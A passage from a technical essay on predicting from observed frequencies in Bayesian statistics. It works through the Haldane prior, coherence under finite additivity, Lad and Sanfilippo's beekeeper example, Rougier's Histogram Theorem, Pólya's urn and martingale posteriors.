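Many statisticians get the same predictions from the Haldane prior, named after the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. Its density is proportional to 1/[θ(1−θ)], which is the beta density with both of its constants set to zero. The area under this curve is infinite, so the prior isn't a probability distribution, and statisticians call it improper. The area is about 4.4 between 0.1 and 0.9, 9.2 between 0.01 and 0.99, and 13.8 between 0.001 and 0.999. Each further tenfold step towards 0 and 1 adds at least another 4.6.

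We can still apply Bayes' rule to it formally. The probability of a record with seven successes and three failures is θ^7 (1−θ)^3, and multiplying the density by this gives θ^6 (1−θ)^2. This has a finite total, so we can rescale it into a proper distribution, whose average is 0.7. The same calculation gives a/N for every mixed record. After an unbroken run, the total is still infinite, so we get no prediction.

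Under the Haldane prior, the formal calculation gives a uniform distribution for θ after one success and one failure. Later predictions are the same as those of someone who starts with Laplace's prior at that point. For example, after seven successes in ten trials, setting aside one success and one failure leaves six successes in eight, and Laplace's rule gives (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 7/10. The two approaches differ only in how they treat the first success and the first failure.

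One way to justify an improper prior is to approximate it with proper ones. Here are the results for beta priors with both constants equal to ε:

| ε | Prediction after 7 in 10 | Prediction after 1 in 1 | Probability that the first eleven events are not all alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Laplace) | 0.6667 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 0.1 | 0.6961 | 0.917 | 0.238 |
| 0.01 | 0.6996 | 0.990 | 0.029 |
| 0.001 | 0.69996 | 0.999 | 0.003 |

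As ε shrinks, the prediction after seven successes in ten approaches 0.7, but the person becomes increasingly certain that no such record will occur. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, argue that checking an improper prior by its agreement in the limit for each record separately is too weak a test, because priors that lead to serious inconsistencies can pass it. They prefer to average the disagreement over all possible records, weighting each by its probability under the approximating prior. In the table's last row, nearly all of that weight falls on unbroken runs, for which the Haldane prior gives no answer to compare.

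### Predicting after an event of probability zero

Suppose the doctor is certain that all the patients will have the same outcome, but seven of the first ten recover. Calculating the conditional probability that the eleventh patient will recover then means dividing zero by zero. The doctor can still name a price for a bet that the eleventh patient will recover, with the bet called off unless exactly seven of the first ten do.

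By the most basic standard, an opponent cannot exploit such prices. *Coherent Predictions are Strategic* (1985) considers a bookmaker who posts odds on two quantities together, and also odds on the second for each value of the first. It shows that the bookmaker avoids a sure loss exactly when the joint probabilities are finitely additive and equal the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the probabilities of the conditions. Mixed records have zero weight in the doctor's average, so the odds the doctor posts after them don't affect it. But this also means that the doctor could equally well answer 0.1 after seven recoveries in ten and still meet this standard.

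*Locally Coherent Rates of Exchange* (Armstrong and Sudderth, 1985) uses a stricter standard, based on the values of tickets relative to each other. Tickets on two events of probability zero are both worthless in dollars, but one may still have a definite value relative to the other. Under the Haldane prior, any particular sequence of seven successes and three failures has weight 1/252, and the same sequence followed by another success has weight 1/360. A ticket on the longer sequence is therefore worth 0.7 of a ticket on the shorter one. Exchange rates are locally coherent if no finite set of trades at those rates makes the trader lose in every case where at least one of the traded events happens.

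The doctor's full opinion then has two layers. The first contains the probabilities of all successes and all failures, and the doctor uses it for anything with a positive probability. The second contains the Haldane weights, which the doctor uses to compare mixed records. The layers are consistent because every unbroken run has infinite weight in the second layer and so outweighs any mixed record. After ten recoveries in ten, this doctor is certain of an eleventh, as the straight rule requires.

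Armstrong and Sudderth prove that every prior, proper or improper, is consistent with some locally coherent set of exchange rates. The doctor who follows the straight rule is therefore safe from a sure loss, even on bets that depend on events of probability zero. A doctor who keeps the first layer and uses Laplace's uniform prior for the second is also safe, so the result gives no reason to prefer the straight rule.

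De Cooman, De Bock and Diniz (2015) reach the same verdict in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*, which lets a person state a range for a probability instead of a single number. In their Haldane inference system, the probability of the first success can be anything from 0 to 1. After one or more events, the probability of the next success is exactly the observed frequency, even if every event so far has had the same outcome. Before any tosses of a coin, the system gives probability zero to the first two being different. After three heads and a tail, the probability that the next two differ is 3/10. The paper concludes that nothing is wrong with these predictions, and that infinitely many proper priors are coherent with them. For two outcomes, these are the priors that divide all their probability between θ = 0 and θ = 1.

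An older theorem gives us reason to expect such proper priors. Lane and Sudderth (1983) proved in *Coherent and Continuous Inference* that in a class of problems that includes this one, where the record can take only finitely many forms, any coherent set of conclusions about θ must come from a proper prior.

de Cooman and colleagues also offer a positive argument for copying the frequency. In the last section, a doctor who classified patients into three types got different predictions from one who used two. Suppose we insist that merging, splitting or renaming the types must never change a prediction, and that after the first event every prediction must be a single number. Then the probability of a type can depend only on its count and the number of events. Merging two types adds their counts and must also add their probabilities, so the probability has to be proportional to the count. The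 probability of all the types together is one, which leaves a/N as the only possibility. This is a real advantage over Carnap's earlier rules, but Carnap's last system avoids the problem too, without requiring certainty about the first two patients.

### Finite additivity and adherent masses

So far, the doctor who copies every frequency has put all the probability on θ being exactly 0 or exactly 1. De Finetti's theory also allows the doctor to be certain that θ is strictly between 0 and 1 and that, for any positive distance we name, θ is within that distance of 0 or 1. If 0 < x < y < 1, the interval from x to y then has probability zero, the interval between 0 and x has probability 1−w, and the interval between y and 1 has probability w. De Finetti called these probabilities adherent masses because they stick to the ends.

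Most textbooks rule out such an opinion by requiring countable additivity, under which the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them happens. Suppose we divide the space between 0 and 1 into infinitely many intervals, each stopping short of both ends. The opinion gives every interval probability zero, so the probabilities add up to 0, although θ is certain to be in one of the intervals. De Finetti required only finite additivity. In *Coherence*, Skyrms describes de Finetti's requirement as protection against a sure loss in a finite number of bets, and finitely additive probabilities are enough for that.

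Finite additivity makes other appealing models possible. In one, each new measurement is equally likely to fall in any gap between the earlier ones, below the lowest, or above the highest, whatever the earlier values were. Bruce Hill showed that no countably additive distribution has this property. *Diffuse Models for Sampling and Predictive Inference* (Lane and Sudderth, 1978) showed that some finitely additive distributions do.

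If someone could place infinitely many bets, however, a doctor with adherent masses could be made to lose money for certain. Suppose the doctor's opinion is the limit of the beta priors in the table above. The doctor then gives probability zero to the first change of outcome coming at the second patient, at the third, and so on. The doctor also gives probability zero to the outcome never changing, because every prior in the table does. One of these things must happen, so an opponent who collects a free one-dollar ticket on each of them is certain to win a dollar. A doctor with all the probability exactly at 0 and 1 avoids this loss, because that doctor is certain that the outcome will never change and charges a full dollar for the ticket on it. De Finetti's defenders can reply that nobody can make infinitely many bets, which seems fair when the bets are supposed to measure real opinions.

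*Approximation of improper priors* (2013) shows how the beta priors can have both kinds of limit. If the range of θ includes 0 and 1, the priors with both constants equal to 1/n converge, as n grows, to a proper distribution with half its probability at each end. That distribution gives mixed records probability zero, so it doesn't determine what to predict after seeing one. The predictions from the beta priors still converge to a/N.

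The adherent masses do not determine the predictions either. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2019) prove in *Improper vs finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities* that the finitely additive limit of a sequence of priors describes only where the probability concentrates, while the improper limit describes the shape of the small amount left inside. For any sequence of priors whose probability all moves to the ends, we can build another with the same finitely additive limits and any improper prior we choose as its improper limit.

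For example, we can spread a small probability ε evenly over all values of θ and divide the rest equally between θ = ε² and θ = 1 − ε². As ε shrinks, half the probability adheres to each end, as with the beta priors in the table. But after seven successes in ten, the prediction approaches Laplace's 8/12 rather than the observed 7/10. So having adherent masses at 0 and 1 doesn't determine whether a person will predict the observed frequency when it lies strictly between 0 and 1.

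### Is it enough to avoid a sure loss?

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed a stronger requirement in 1955, now called strict coherence, which Kemeny and Carnap also supported. A person's prices are strictly coherent if no set of bets at those prices could lose the person money but never win any. This rules out giving probability 0 or 1 to anything that might turn out either way. After the first patient recovers, a doctor who follows the straight rule would pay a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if the second patient recovers. The doctor can't gain from this bet and loses the dollar if the second patient doesn't recover.

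Armstrong and Sudderth show that exchange rates are strictly coherent only if a single measure gives every possible event a finite, positive value. The doctor's two layers fail this condition. But Armstrong and Sudderth find the condition "a bit stringent", because many ordinary priors fail it too. For example, the uniform prior gives probability zero to θ being exactly 1/2, even though θ could be 1/2.

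That is a good objection to requiring strict coherence for every statement about θ. But nobody can settle a bet on whether θ is exactly 1/2, so we could apply the requirement only to finite records of observable events. Laplace's rule and all of Carnap's rules with a positive, finite λ then satisfy it. The doctor who predicts the observed frequency whenever the record includes both recoveries and failures, whatever the sample size, violates it. This doctor gives probability zero to one recovery and one failure among the first two patients, a result any clinic could observe.

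The main problem remains even without the zeros. A doctor who uses the beta prior with ε = 0.001 gives every finite record a positive probability and so passes the restricted test. After seven of ten patients recover, this doctor's prediction differs from the observed frequency by only 0.00004. But before treating anyone, the doctor was 99.7% sure that the first eleven patients would all have the same outcome, and very few doctors would believe that about a treatment that works for some people and not for others.

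## Can the frequency be copied over a limited range?

The doctor in the last section was almost certain of an unbroken run because the promise to copy the observed frequency covered every mixed record, even one recovery in a hundred patients. Few people would promise so much. The beekeeper from the opening section promises to copy the frequency only over a limited range, and Lad and Sanfilippo work out what even this promise implies.

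Before inspecting 100 hives for new queen cells, the beekeeper makes three commitments about the probability that the next hive will have them. If between 25 and 60 of the 100 hives have queen cells, the probability will equal the observed frequency. A higher count will never lead to a lower probability. The probability will be at least 0.10 even if no hives have queen cells, and at most 0.70 even if all of them do. The beekeeper is not predicting that the count will fall between 25 and 60.

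### Four ways to complete the opinion

The count can be anything from 0 to 100, so the beekeeper needs 101 predictions. The first commitment determines 36 of them. The other 65 (25 for counts below the range and 40 above it) can take any values that satisfy the other two commitments, because predictions strictly between 0 and 1 at a single sample size are always coherent.

Inside the range, the odds formula determines the relative probabilities of the totals. For totals from 25 to 61 among 101 hives, q(a,101) is proportional to 1/[a(101−a)], as it was for the doctor, so a total of 25 is about a third more probable than a total of 50. The probability of the whole range depends on the remaining 65 predictions, and Lad and Sanfilippo compare four ways of choosing them.

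The strict extreme uses 0.25 for every count below 25 and 0.60 for every count above 60. The weak extreme uses 0.10 and 0.70 for those counts. The linear completion rises in a straight line from 0.10 at a count of 0 to 0.25 at 25, and again from 0.60 at 60 to 0.70 at 100. The quartic completion connects the same points with smooth curves that join the copied range without a kink and flatten out at the ends.

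The odds formula gives these results for three of them:

| Completion | Prediction after 0 in 100 | After 20 | After 80 | Probability that 25 to 61 of 101 hives have queen cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict extreme | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Linear | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Weak extreme | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.0003 |

The strict extreme and the linear completion imply similar opinions, and the quartic completion lies between the strict and weak extremes. No opinion that satisfies the commitments gives the range a higher probability than the strict extreme does. For example, if the beekeeper lowers the prediction after 24 hives in 100, a total of 24 becomes more probable relative to a total of 25, which moves probability out of the range.

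The doctor's problem recurs at the weak extreme. A beekeeper who would answer 0.25 after finding queen cells in 25 of 100 hives, but 0.10 after finding them in 24, must think a total of 24 in 101 hives almost three times as probable as a total of 25. The totals just below 24 are more probable still, and the beekeeper is more than 99.8% sure that fewer than 25 of the 101 hives have queen cells. The promise to copy the frequency then covers only cases the beekeeper thinks almost certainly won't happen.

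This opinion is also very sensitive to the ceiling. Lad and Sanfilippo find that raising the ceiling from 0.70 to 0.83 moves almost all the probability from totals of around a tenth of the hives to totals above three quarters of them. With a ceiling of 0.79, the two groups of totals are about equally probable. They include the weak extreme only to show how extreme an opinion the commitments allow, and consider its sudden jumps unrealistic. This opinion also conflicts with the beekeeper's intention to move unusual frequencies towards the range. After 24 hives in 100, its answer of 0.10 is farther from the range than the observed 0.24.

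The strict extreme gives the same range of frequencies a higher probability as the sample grows. The probability is 0.77 for 100 hives, about 0.90 for 1,000 and about 0.99 for 100,000. At 100,000, a graph of the probabilities looks like a box with a sagging top, which is highest at the two ends of the range and lowest at one half. The graph for the linear completion looks identical.

### Smaller samples

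A promise about 100 hives also restricts the probabilities the beekeeper can give after fewer hives. The identity that links sample sizes gives the odds on a success after a successes in N−1 events as p(a,N) divided by 1 − p(a+1,N). If the beekeeper copies the frequency at both a and a+1, these odds are a to N−1−a, so the probability is a/(N−1). Copying any two neighbouring frequencies at one sample size therefore forces the beekeeper to copy one at the next smaller size.

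The 36 copied frequencies at 100 hives, for counts from 25 to 60, form 35 neighbouring pairs, so the beekeeper must also copy the frequency at 99 hives for counts from 25 to 59, at 98 hives for counts from 25 to 58, and so on. At 65 hives only the count of 25 remains. By Lad and Sanfilippo's third theorem, copying for counts from a₁ to a₂ at size N requires copying for counts from a₁ to a₂ − (N−n) at each smaller size n, until only a₁ remains at n = N − (a₂−a₁).

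For any sample of 65 to 100 hives, the beekeeper must copy the frequency whenever at least 25 hives have queen cells and at least 40 do not. In a sample of 80, this applies when 25 to 40 hives have queen cells, which gives frequencies from 0.31 to 0.50. In a sample of 65, it applies only when exactly 25 do, a frequency of 0.385.

The theorem also has an intuitive explanation, which Lad and Sanfilippo present as a diagram of intersecting lines. We can write any two neighbouring predictions, provided the second is higher, as if the person had added the same imaginary data to both records, say α successes in λ events. By the identity, adding these data also gives the prediction for the sample with one event fewer. Someone who copies the frequency in both records has added no imaginary data, so they must also copy the frequency in the smaller sample.

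These consequences seem harmless. A beekeeper who would answer 0.40 after 40 hives in 100 has little reason not to answer 0.385 after 25 in 65. The floor and the ceiling also apply to smaller samples.

### Larger samples

Suppose the beekeeper inspects one more hive before making a prediction. If 40 of the 101 hives have queen cells, the frequency is 40/101, or about 0.396. This is well inside the range, so it would be natural to copy this frequency too.

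The identity now links the predictions after 101 hives to those after 100. The beekeeper has already set p(40,100) at 40/100, which means odds of 40 to 60, so adding p(40,101) = 40/101 gives

40/60 = (40/101) / [1 − p(41,101)].

The only solution is p(41,101) = 41/101. Putting that into the identity for the next count, where p(41,100) is 41/100, gives p(42,101) = 42/101. Repeating this step upwards ends with p(60,100), which gives p(61,101) = 61/101. Repeating it downwards ends with p(25,101) = 25/101. Copying one frequency at 101 hives has therefore forced the beekeeper to copy all 37 frequencies from 0.248 to 0.604, a slightly wider range than the original. This is Lad and Sanfilippo's fourth theorem. As with smaller samples, the beekeeper must copy the frequency whenever at least 25 hives have queen cells and at least 40 do not.

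The identity allows the beekeeper to copy none of the frequencies at 101 hives, but the resulting predictions are peculiar. If the prediction after 40 hives in 101 is slightly above 40/101, the prediction after 41 must be below 41/101 by one and a half times as much. The prediction after 42 must then be above 42/101, and so on through the range. Nobody inspecting hives would have a reason to make predictions that zigzag around the observed frequencies. Anyone who copies exactly at 100 hives, and regards at least one hive beyond the 101st as exchangeable with them, will therefore find it hard to avoid copying at 101 too.

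The extra width is tiny for one hive, but it accumulates. By 134 hives, the copied range includes a count of 94, where the frequency is just over 0.70. This conflicts with the ceiling that the beekeeper set for 100 hives. Suppose all of the first 100 hives have queen cells. Then at least 100 of the first 134 will, so the prediction after 134 hives would be at least 94/134, as long as higher counts never lower it. The prediction after the first 100 is an average of these possible later predictions, so it must also be above 0.70. The beekeeper has to either give up the ceiling or stop copying the frequency before the sample reaches 134.

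Lad and Sanfilippo follow the habit of copying the frequency up to 100,000 hives. The beekeeper must then copy it for every count from 25 to 99,960, or from 0.00025 to 0.9996. (They print the upper end as 0.99940, but their count gives 0.99960.) Before inspecting any hives, this beekeeper can give a probability of at most about 9% that between 25% and 60% of them have queen cells, and must give at least 44% that fewer than 1% or more than 99% do. As the sample grows further, nearly all the probability concentrates near 0 and 1, and in the limit it forms the adherent masses described in the last section.

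The beekeeper wanted to copy the observed frequency only when it was between 0.25 and 0.60, whatever the number of hives. But applying this rule exactly from 100 hives upwards commits the beekeeper to almost the same opinion as the doctor's.

### Fixing the range at a large sample instead

The beekeeper can avoid this by promising to copy the frequency for the largest sample of interest and accepting whatever predictions this implies for smaller ones. For an apiary of 5,000 hives, the natural choice is to copy the frequency when predicting the last hive after inspecting the other 4,999. Lad and Sanfilippo recommend restricted copying for finite populations like this one, with N+1 no larger than the population size.

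The example again uses 100,000 hives. Suppose the beekeeper promises to copy the frequency after 100,000 hives if between 25,000 and 60,000 have queen cells. By the third theorem, the beekeeper copies it exactly only in samples of at least 65,000. At 100 hives the beekeeper doesn't have to copy the frequency, but with the linear or strict completion the predictions are still very close to it between about 0.34 and 0.51. Outside that interval they diverge from it, and they level off near 0.25 and 0.60 instead of the original 0.10 and 0.70.

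We can calculate these predictions from a simple prior. If we keep the range between two frequencies θ₁ and θ₂ and let N grow, opinions with the strict or linear completion approach a mixture of coins whose prior density is

1/[c θ(1−θ)] for θ between θ₁ and θ₂, and zero elsewhere.

This is the Haldane prior restricted to this range. The restriction removes the parts near 0 and 1 that made the prior's total infinite, so the result is a proper probability distribution. The constant c is the difference between the natural logarithms of the odds at the two ends. For the beekeeper, the odds are 1/3 at the lower end and 3/2 at the upper end, so c is the natural logarithm of 4.5, or about 1.504.

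One step in Lad and Sanfilippo's proof of this limit is wrong. For the strict extreme, they argue that the probability below the range disappears because the chance of a binomial proportion falling below its mean goes to zero. That chance actually approaches one half. The conclusion still holds because the probability outside the range shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, from 23% at 100 hives to 10% at 1,000 and 1% at 100,000.

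Under the beekeeper's cut-off prior, the predictions are:

| Observed frequency | Prediction after 100 hives | Prediction after 1,000 hives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.286 | 0.261 |
| 0.30 | 0.311 | 0.300 |
| 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.50 | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.561 | 0.588 |

This beekeeper's probability does not exactly match the observed frequency after 100 hives. With a count of 25, for example, it is 0.286 instead of 0.25. But the opinion applies to any number of hives, and the only strange belief it requires about the apiary as a whole is certainty that the long-run frequency lies between 0.25 and 0.60. A beekeeper who wants to avoid that certainty can use a prior that decreases gradually outside the range.

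### The gap between prediction and frequency

We need a formula for the gap between the prediction and the observed frequency to see how much difference a gradual fall would make. We write the prior density as h(θ)/[θ(1−θ)]. If h is constant, this is the Haldane prior, so h describes how far the prior departs from Haldane's.

After a successes in N events, the posterior density (the prior updated on the record) is proportional to

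θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(N−a−1) h(θ).

The derivative of θ^a (1−θ)^(N−a) is (a − Nθ) θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(N−a−1). Integrating by parts from 0 to 1 therefore gives

∫ (a − Nθ) θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(N−a−1) h(θ) dθ = [θ^a (1−θ)^(N−a) h(θ)] − ∫ θ^a (1−θ)^(N−a) h′(θ) dθ.

The term in square brackets is its value at θ = 1 minus its value at θ = 0. For a mixed record and a smooth, bounded h, both values are zero. Now divide both sides by the total weight of the posterior, ∫ θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(N−a−1) h(θ) dθ. Since p(a,N) is the posterior mean of θ, the left side becomes a − N × p(a,N). The right side becomes minus the posterior mean of θ(1−θ)h′(θ)/h(θ). Rearranging, we get

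p(a,N) − a/N = (1/N) × posterior mean of θ(1−θ) h′(θ)/h(θ).

We can check this on the uniform prior, for which h(θ) = θ(1−θ). Then θ(1−θ)h′(θ)/h(θ) is 1 − 2θ, and its posterior mean is 1 − 2p(a,N). Solving p − a/N = (1 − 2p)/N gives Laplace's rule, p = (a+1)/(N+2). After seven recoveries in ten, p is 2/3, or about 0.667, and the observed frequency is 0.7, so the gap is (1 − 4/3)/10 = −1/30.

If h is constant, h′ is zero and the prediction equals the frequency for every mixed record. Hartigan (1998), in *The Maximum Likelihood Prior*, uses the same kind of argument for exponential families, a broad class of models. He looks for the prior whose estimates agree with maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter value that makes the data most probable. For successes and failures, the maximum likelihood estimate is a/N and the prior is Haldane's. His argument requires the record to have probability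 zero at both ends of the parameter's range. An unbroken run doesn't meet this condition, because a run of successes has probability 1 when θ is 1.

For large samples, the posterior is concentrated near a/N, so we can replace the posterior mean in the formula with the value at θ = a/N. *Objective Priors* (2011) derives a general approximation of this kind, with an error that shrinks faster than 1/N. It also shows that the matching prior depends on what we are estimating. If we want the posterior mean of the log-odds to match its maximum likelihood estimate, we need a prior density proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)) instead. Here we want to match the posterior mean of θ itself, because that is the probability of the next event.

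The approximation shows how flat h needs to be. Suppose the beekeeper finds queen cells in 40 of 100 hives. If h rises by about 1% for each percentage point of θ around 0.40, then h′/h is about 1, and the prediction exceeds the frequency by about 0.4 × 0.6/100, or 0.0024. If the slope were ten times as steep, the difference would be about 0.024, which the beekeeper might notice.

With a sharp cut-off, h is constant inside the range, but the term in square brackets no longer vanishes, because the integration now stops at θ₁ and θ₂. The gap is then

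p(a,N) − a/N = (1/N) × [θ₁(1−θ₁) π(θ₁) − θ₂(1−θ₂) π(θ₂)],

where π(θ₁) and π(θ₂) are the posterior densities at the two ends. If h also varies inside the range, the two kinds of gap add together. The lower end pushes the prediction up and the upper end pushes it down, each in proportion to how plausible that end still is after the data. After 40 hives in 100, neither end is plausible and the prediction exceeds the frequency by only 0.0001. After 25 in 100, the lower end is highly plausible and the prediction exceeds the frequency by 0.036.

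Before the cut, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.045 for 100 hives with a frequency near 0.3 or 0.4. The probability for the next hive therefore nearly equals the observed frequency when that frequency is at least about two standard deviations inside the range, from roughly 0.34 to 0.51. This matches what Lad and Sanfilippo found from their graph. With 1,000 hives, the standard deviation is about 0.014, and the interval covers most of the range.

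### Checking a single record

Few beekeepers could say how steep their h is. Rougier (2015), in *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference*, suggests an easier question. Once the data are in, one more observation would give a different total for each type it could be, and the beekeeper can ask how much more probable one of these totals seemed beforehand than another.

If 40 of 100 hives have queen cells, the next hive will bring the total to either 40 or 41 in 101. Let 1+β be the probability of the more probable total divided by that of the less probable one, both as judged before the inspection. Under Rougier's "Histogram Theorem", the prediction for two outcomes differs from Laplace's rule, (a+1)/(N+2), by at most β/2. The theorem requires only exchangeability, not a θ or an infinite sequence. It also covers any number of types, k, with (n_i+1)/(N+k) in place of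 Laplace's rule. For two outcomes, the odds formula gives a tighter bound of β/4.

If the beekeeper thought neither total more than 5% more probable than the other, β is at most 0.05 and the prediction must be within 0.0125 of Laplace's rule. For 40 hives in 100, Laplace's rule is only 0.002 from the observed frequency, so the prediction must be within 0.0145 of the observed frequency, or about one and a half percentage points. The beekeeper doesn't need to have promised anything in advance or to have an opinion about the other totals.

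The same test works in reverse. Suppose the beekeeper has seen the event in 40 of 100 hives but refuses to copy the frequency, and gives the next hive a probability of 0.30. The odds formula then implies that, before seeing any hives, the beekeeper considered a total of 40 in 101 about 1.6 times as probable as a total of 41. Rougier points out that rejecting the approximation reveals a strong opinion, possibly one the person didn't know they had. A beekeeper who can't explain why 40 should be so much more probable than 41 should reconsider the answer of 0.30.

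Rougier prefers Laplace's rule to the observed frequency when the two differ noticeably and the person has no strong beliefs. He thinks this can happen only in small studies, meaning those with fewer than nine observations per possible outcome, or fewer than 18 in total when there are two outcomes. He argues partly from the upper limits he can prove on the error, which are larger for a slightly modified observed frequency than for Laplace's rule. But a larger upper limit doesn't show that the error itself is larger. In the clinic, the opinions behind 8/12 and 0.7 differed only slightly about two neighbouring totals, and a person without strong beliefs could easily hold either.

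With 100 hives and a frequency between 0.25 and 0.60, the two answers differ by less than half a percentage point, so the choice hardly matters for the beekeeper. After seeing the count, the beekeeper can use the observed frequency as a good approximation without committing to copy it exactly at every sample size.

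## Can one start from the sample frequency and leave out the prior?

The doctor who copied every mixed frequency got into trouble by promising to do so before seeing any data. Suppose instead that the doctor made no such promise and has seen seven of ten patients recover. The doctor gives the eleventh patient a 7/10 probability of recovery. If that patient recovers, the twelfth gets 8/11, and if not, 7/11. The doctor keeps updating the frequency and using it to predict the next patient's recovery for as long as the clinic stays open.

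### Pólya's urn

An urn model named after the mathematician George Pólya produces the same predictions. The urn starts with seven black balls for the recoveries and three white balls for the failures. We draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another ball of the same colour. The probability that the next ball is black is always the share of black balls in the urn, which is the observed frequency of recoveries, including the original ten patients.

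The draws are exchangeable. Black then white has probability 7/10 × 3/11, and white then black has probability 3/10 × 7/11, which is the same. In longer sequences the denominators are always 10, 11, 12 and so on, while the numerators are 7, 8, 9, … for the black draws and 3, 4, 5, … for the white ones, in whatever order the colours come up. The probability of any particular sequence with s black and t white draws is therefore

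[7 × 8 × … × (6+s)] × [3 × 4 × … × (2+t)] / [10 × 11 × … × (9+s+t)].

De Finetti's theorem says that some distribution of the long-run frequency θ gives these probabilities. It is the one with density 252 × θ^6 (1−θ)^2, because averaging θ^s (1−θ)^t over this density gives exactly the product above. This is a member of the beta family, which statisticians write as Beta(7, 3). An urn that starts with a black and N−a white balls leads to Beta(a, N−a), with mean a/N and standard deviation

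√[(a/N)(1 − a/N)/(N+1)].

After seven recoveries in ten, the doctor's distribution for the long-run recovery rate has mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.138. The doctor is 90% sure that the rate lies between about 0.45 and 0.90, and puts the probability that it is below one half at 9%. After 700 recoveries in 1,000, the standard deviation would be only 0.014. So the doctor has a full probability distribution for the long-run rate, although we specified only how to predict one patient at a time.

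A beta distribution needs two positive numbers, but if all ten patients recovered, one of them is zero. The urn then contains no white balls, so every draw is black, and the doctor is as certain of further recoveries as under the straight rule.

The doctor has in effect used a prior, because Beta(7, 3) is what the Haldane prior gives after seven successes in ten. No other prior gives it, since Bayes' rule multiplies every prior by the same θ^7 (1−θ)^3. The Haldane prior is improper, so nobody who started with a proper prior for all the patients, including the first ten, can arrive at exactly this urn.

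A doctor who had no opinion before seeing the record has broken no earlier commitment. A doctor who did have an opinion can come very close to the urn. If we cut off the Haldane prior at 0.01 and 0.99, it becomes proper, and the prediction after seven recoveries in ten is 0.69998. This prior expresses a somewhat lopsided but not absurd opinion, giving a probability of 0.21 that the first two patients have different outcomes, against 0.33 under Laplace's rule.

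### The Bayesian bootstrap

Statisticians call sampling from this urn the bootstrap. Bradley Efron introduced it in 1979 as a way to estimate how much a result would vary if we could repeat the study. For the clinic, we draw ten patients at random from the ten in the record, allowing repeats, and note the share who recovered. When we do this thousands of times, the shares average 0.7 and have a standard deviation of 0.145.

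Donald Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap of 1981 instead gives the ten patients random weights that add up to one, with all combinations of weights equally likely. The total weight of the seven who recovered then has a Beta(7, 3) distribution. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, explain the weights by drawing from an urn. Each patient is a ball of a different colour, and we return every ball we draw along with another of the same colour. As the draws continue without end, the shares of the ten colours converge to the random weights.

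The two bootstraps therefore start from the same observed frequencies but differ in what happens after each draw. Efron's method leaves the urn unchanged and stops after ten draws, so it describes how the observed frequency would vary from one study to another. Rubin's method keeps the original ten patients fixed and treats each draw as a new patient to learn from, so it describes uncertainty about the long-run frequency given this record.

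### Making the predictions first

Fong and colleagues generalise this idea. They argue that we are uncertain about a recovery rate because we are missing data: if we had the outcome of every patient, past and future, we could simply calculate it. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a rule for predicting the next observation from the earlier ones.
2. Simulate an observation from the rule, add it to the data, and repeat until the quantity of interest has almost stopped changing.
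3. Record that quantity.
4. Go back to the real data and run the simulation again, many times.

They call the distribution of the recorded values a martingale posterior. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. The doctor's predictions have this property, since 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7. If the prediction rule comes from an ordinary prior, the method gives the ordinary posterior, by Doob's theorem of 1949. With the observed frequency as the rule, it gives the Bayesian bootstrap.

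In practice the simulation has to stop. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) runs the simulation until the data set is ten times its original size. For the clinic, that would be 100 patients, and the simulated frequencies would have a standard deviation of 0.131, slightly less than the 0.138 for the endless urn.

Much of the appeal is practical. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the usual way to simulate from a complicated posterior distribution, can be slow and need expert attention, while separate runs of a predictive simulation can be done in parallel. The prediction rule can also be one for which nobody has written down a prior. *TabMGP* (2025), for example, uses TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data.

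*Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) calls the martingale posterior "prior-free", but defines this to mean only that nobody specifies an explicit prior for the model's parameter. That restriction is sensible, because a doctor who chooses the urn also chooses a distribution for the long-run frequency, even if they never work it out.

Without a prior, one must instead choose how far each new observation moves the prediction. Fong and colleagues faced this choice when they developed a rule for measurements that gives the i-th observation a certain weight in the updated prediction. An earlier proposal used the weight 1/(i+1), which predicted well, but their simulations from it showed too little uncertainty about the long run. They replaced it with a weight that is nearly twice as large in big samples, partly because it worked much better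 in practice. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) takes a different approach to making the uncertainty reliable. It starts the simulations from bootstrap resamples of the data and combines the results.

### When the order matters again

The urn's draws are exchangeable, but a martingale posterior doesn't require exchangeability. Fong and colleagues instead require that the predictions converge and that the expected value of their limit equal the current prediction. Both hold if, given the data so far, every future observation has the same distribution. This condition is weaker than exchangeability, and they acknowledge that adopting it means giving up the usual coherence of belief updating.

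Suppose a doctor starts with a 0.7 probability of recovery and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, counting a recovery as 1 and a failure as 0. Forecasters call this exponential smoothing. A recovery followed by a failure takes the probability from 0.7 to 0.73 and then to 0.657. A failure followed by a recovery takes it to 0.63 and then to 0.667. The counts are the same, but the next patient's probability differs because the later outcome has more weight. This rule contradicts the doctor's initial judgement that the order of the patients carries no information.

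The rule satisfies both of Fong and colleagues' conditions. The expected next prediction is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.63 = 0.7, and the predictions settle down. But they can settle only at 0 or 1, because at any value in between, each new patient still changes the prediction noticeably. The doctor is therefore certain that in the long run the treatment will work on either practically everyone (with probability 0.7) or practically no one (with probability 0.3).

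| Rule after 7 recoveries in 10 | Next patient recovers | Next two both recover | Next ten all recover | Long-run frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.490 | 0.028 | Exactly 0.7 |
| Pólya's urn | 0.700 | 0.509 | 0.087 | Beta(7, 3) |
| Smoothing by a tenth | 0.700 | 0.511 | 0.111 | 0 or 1 |

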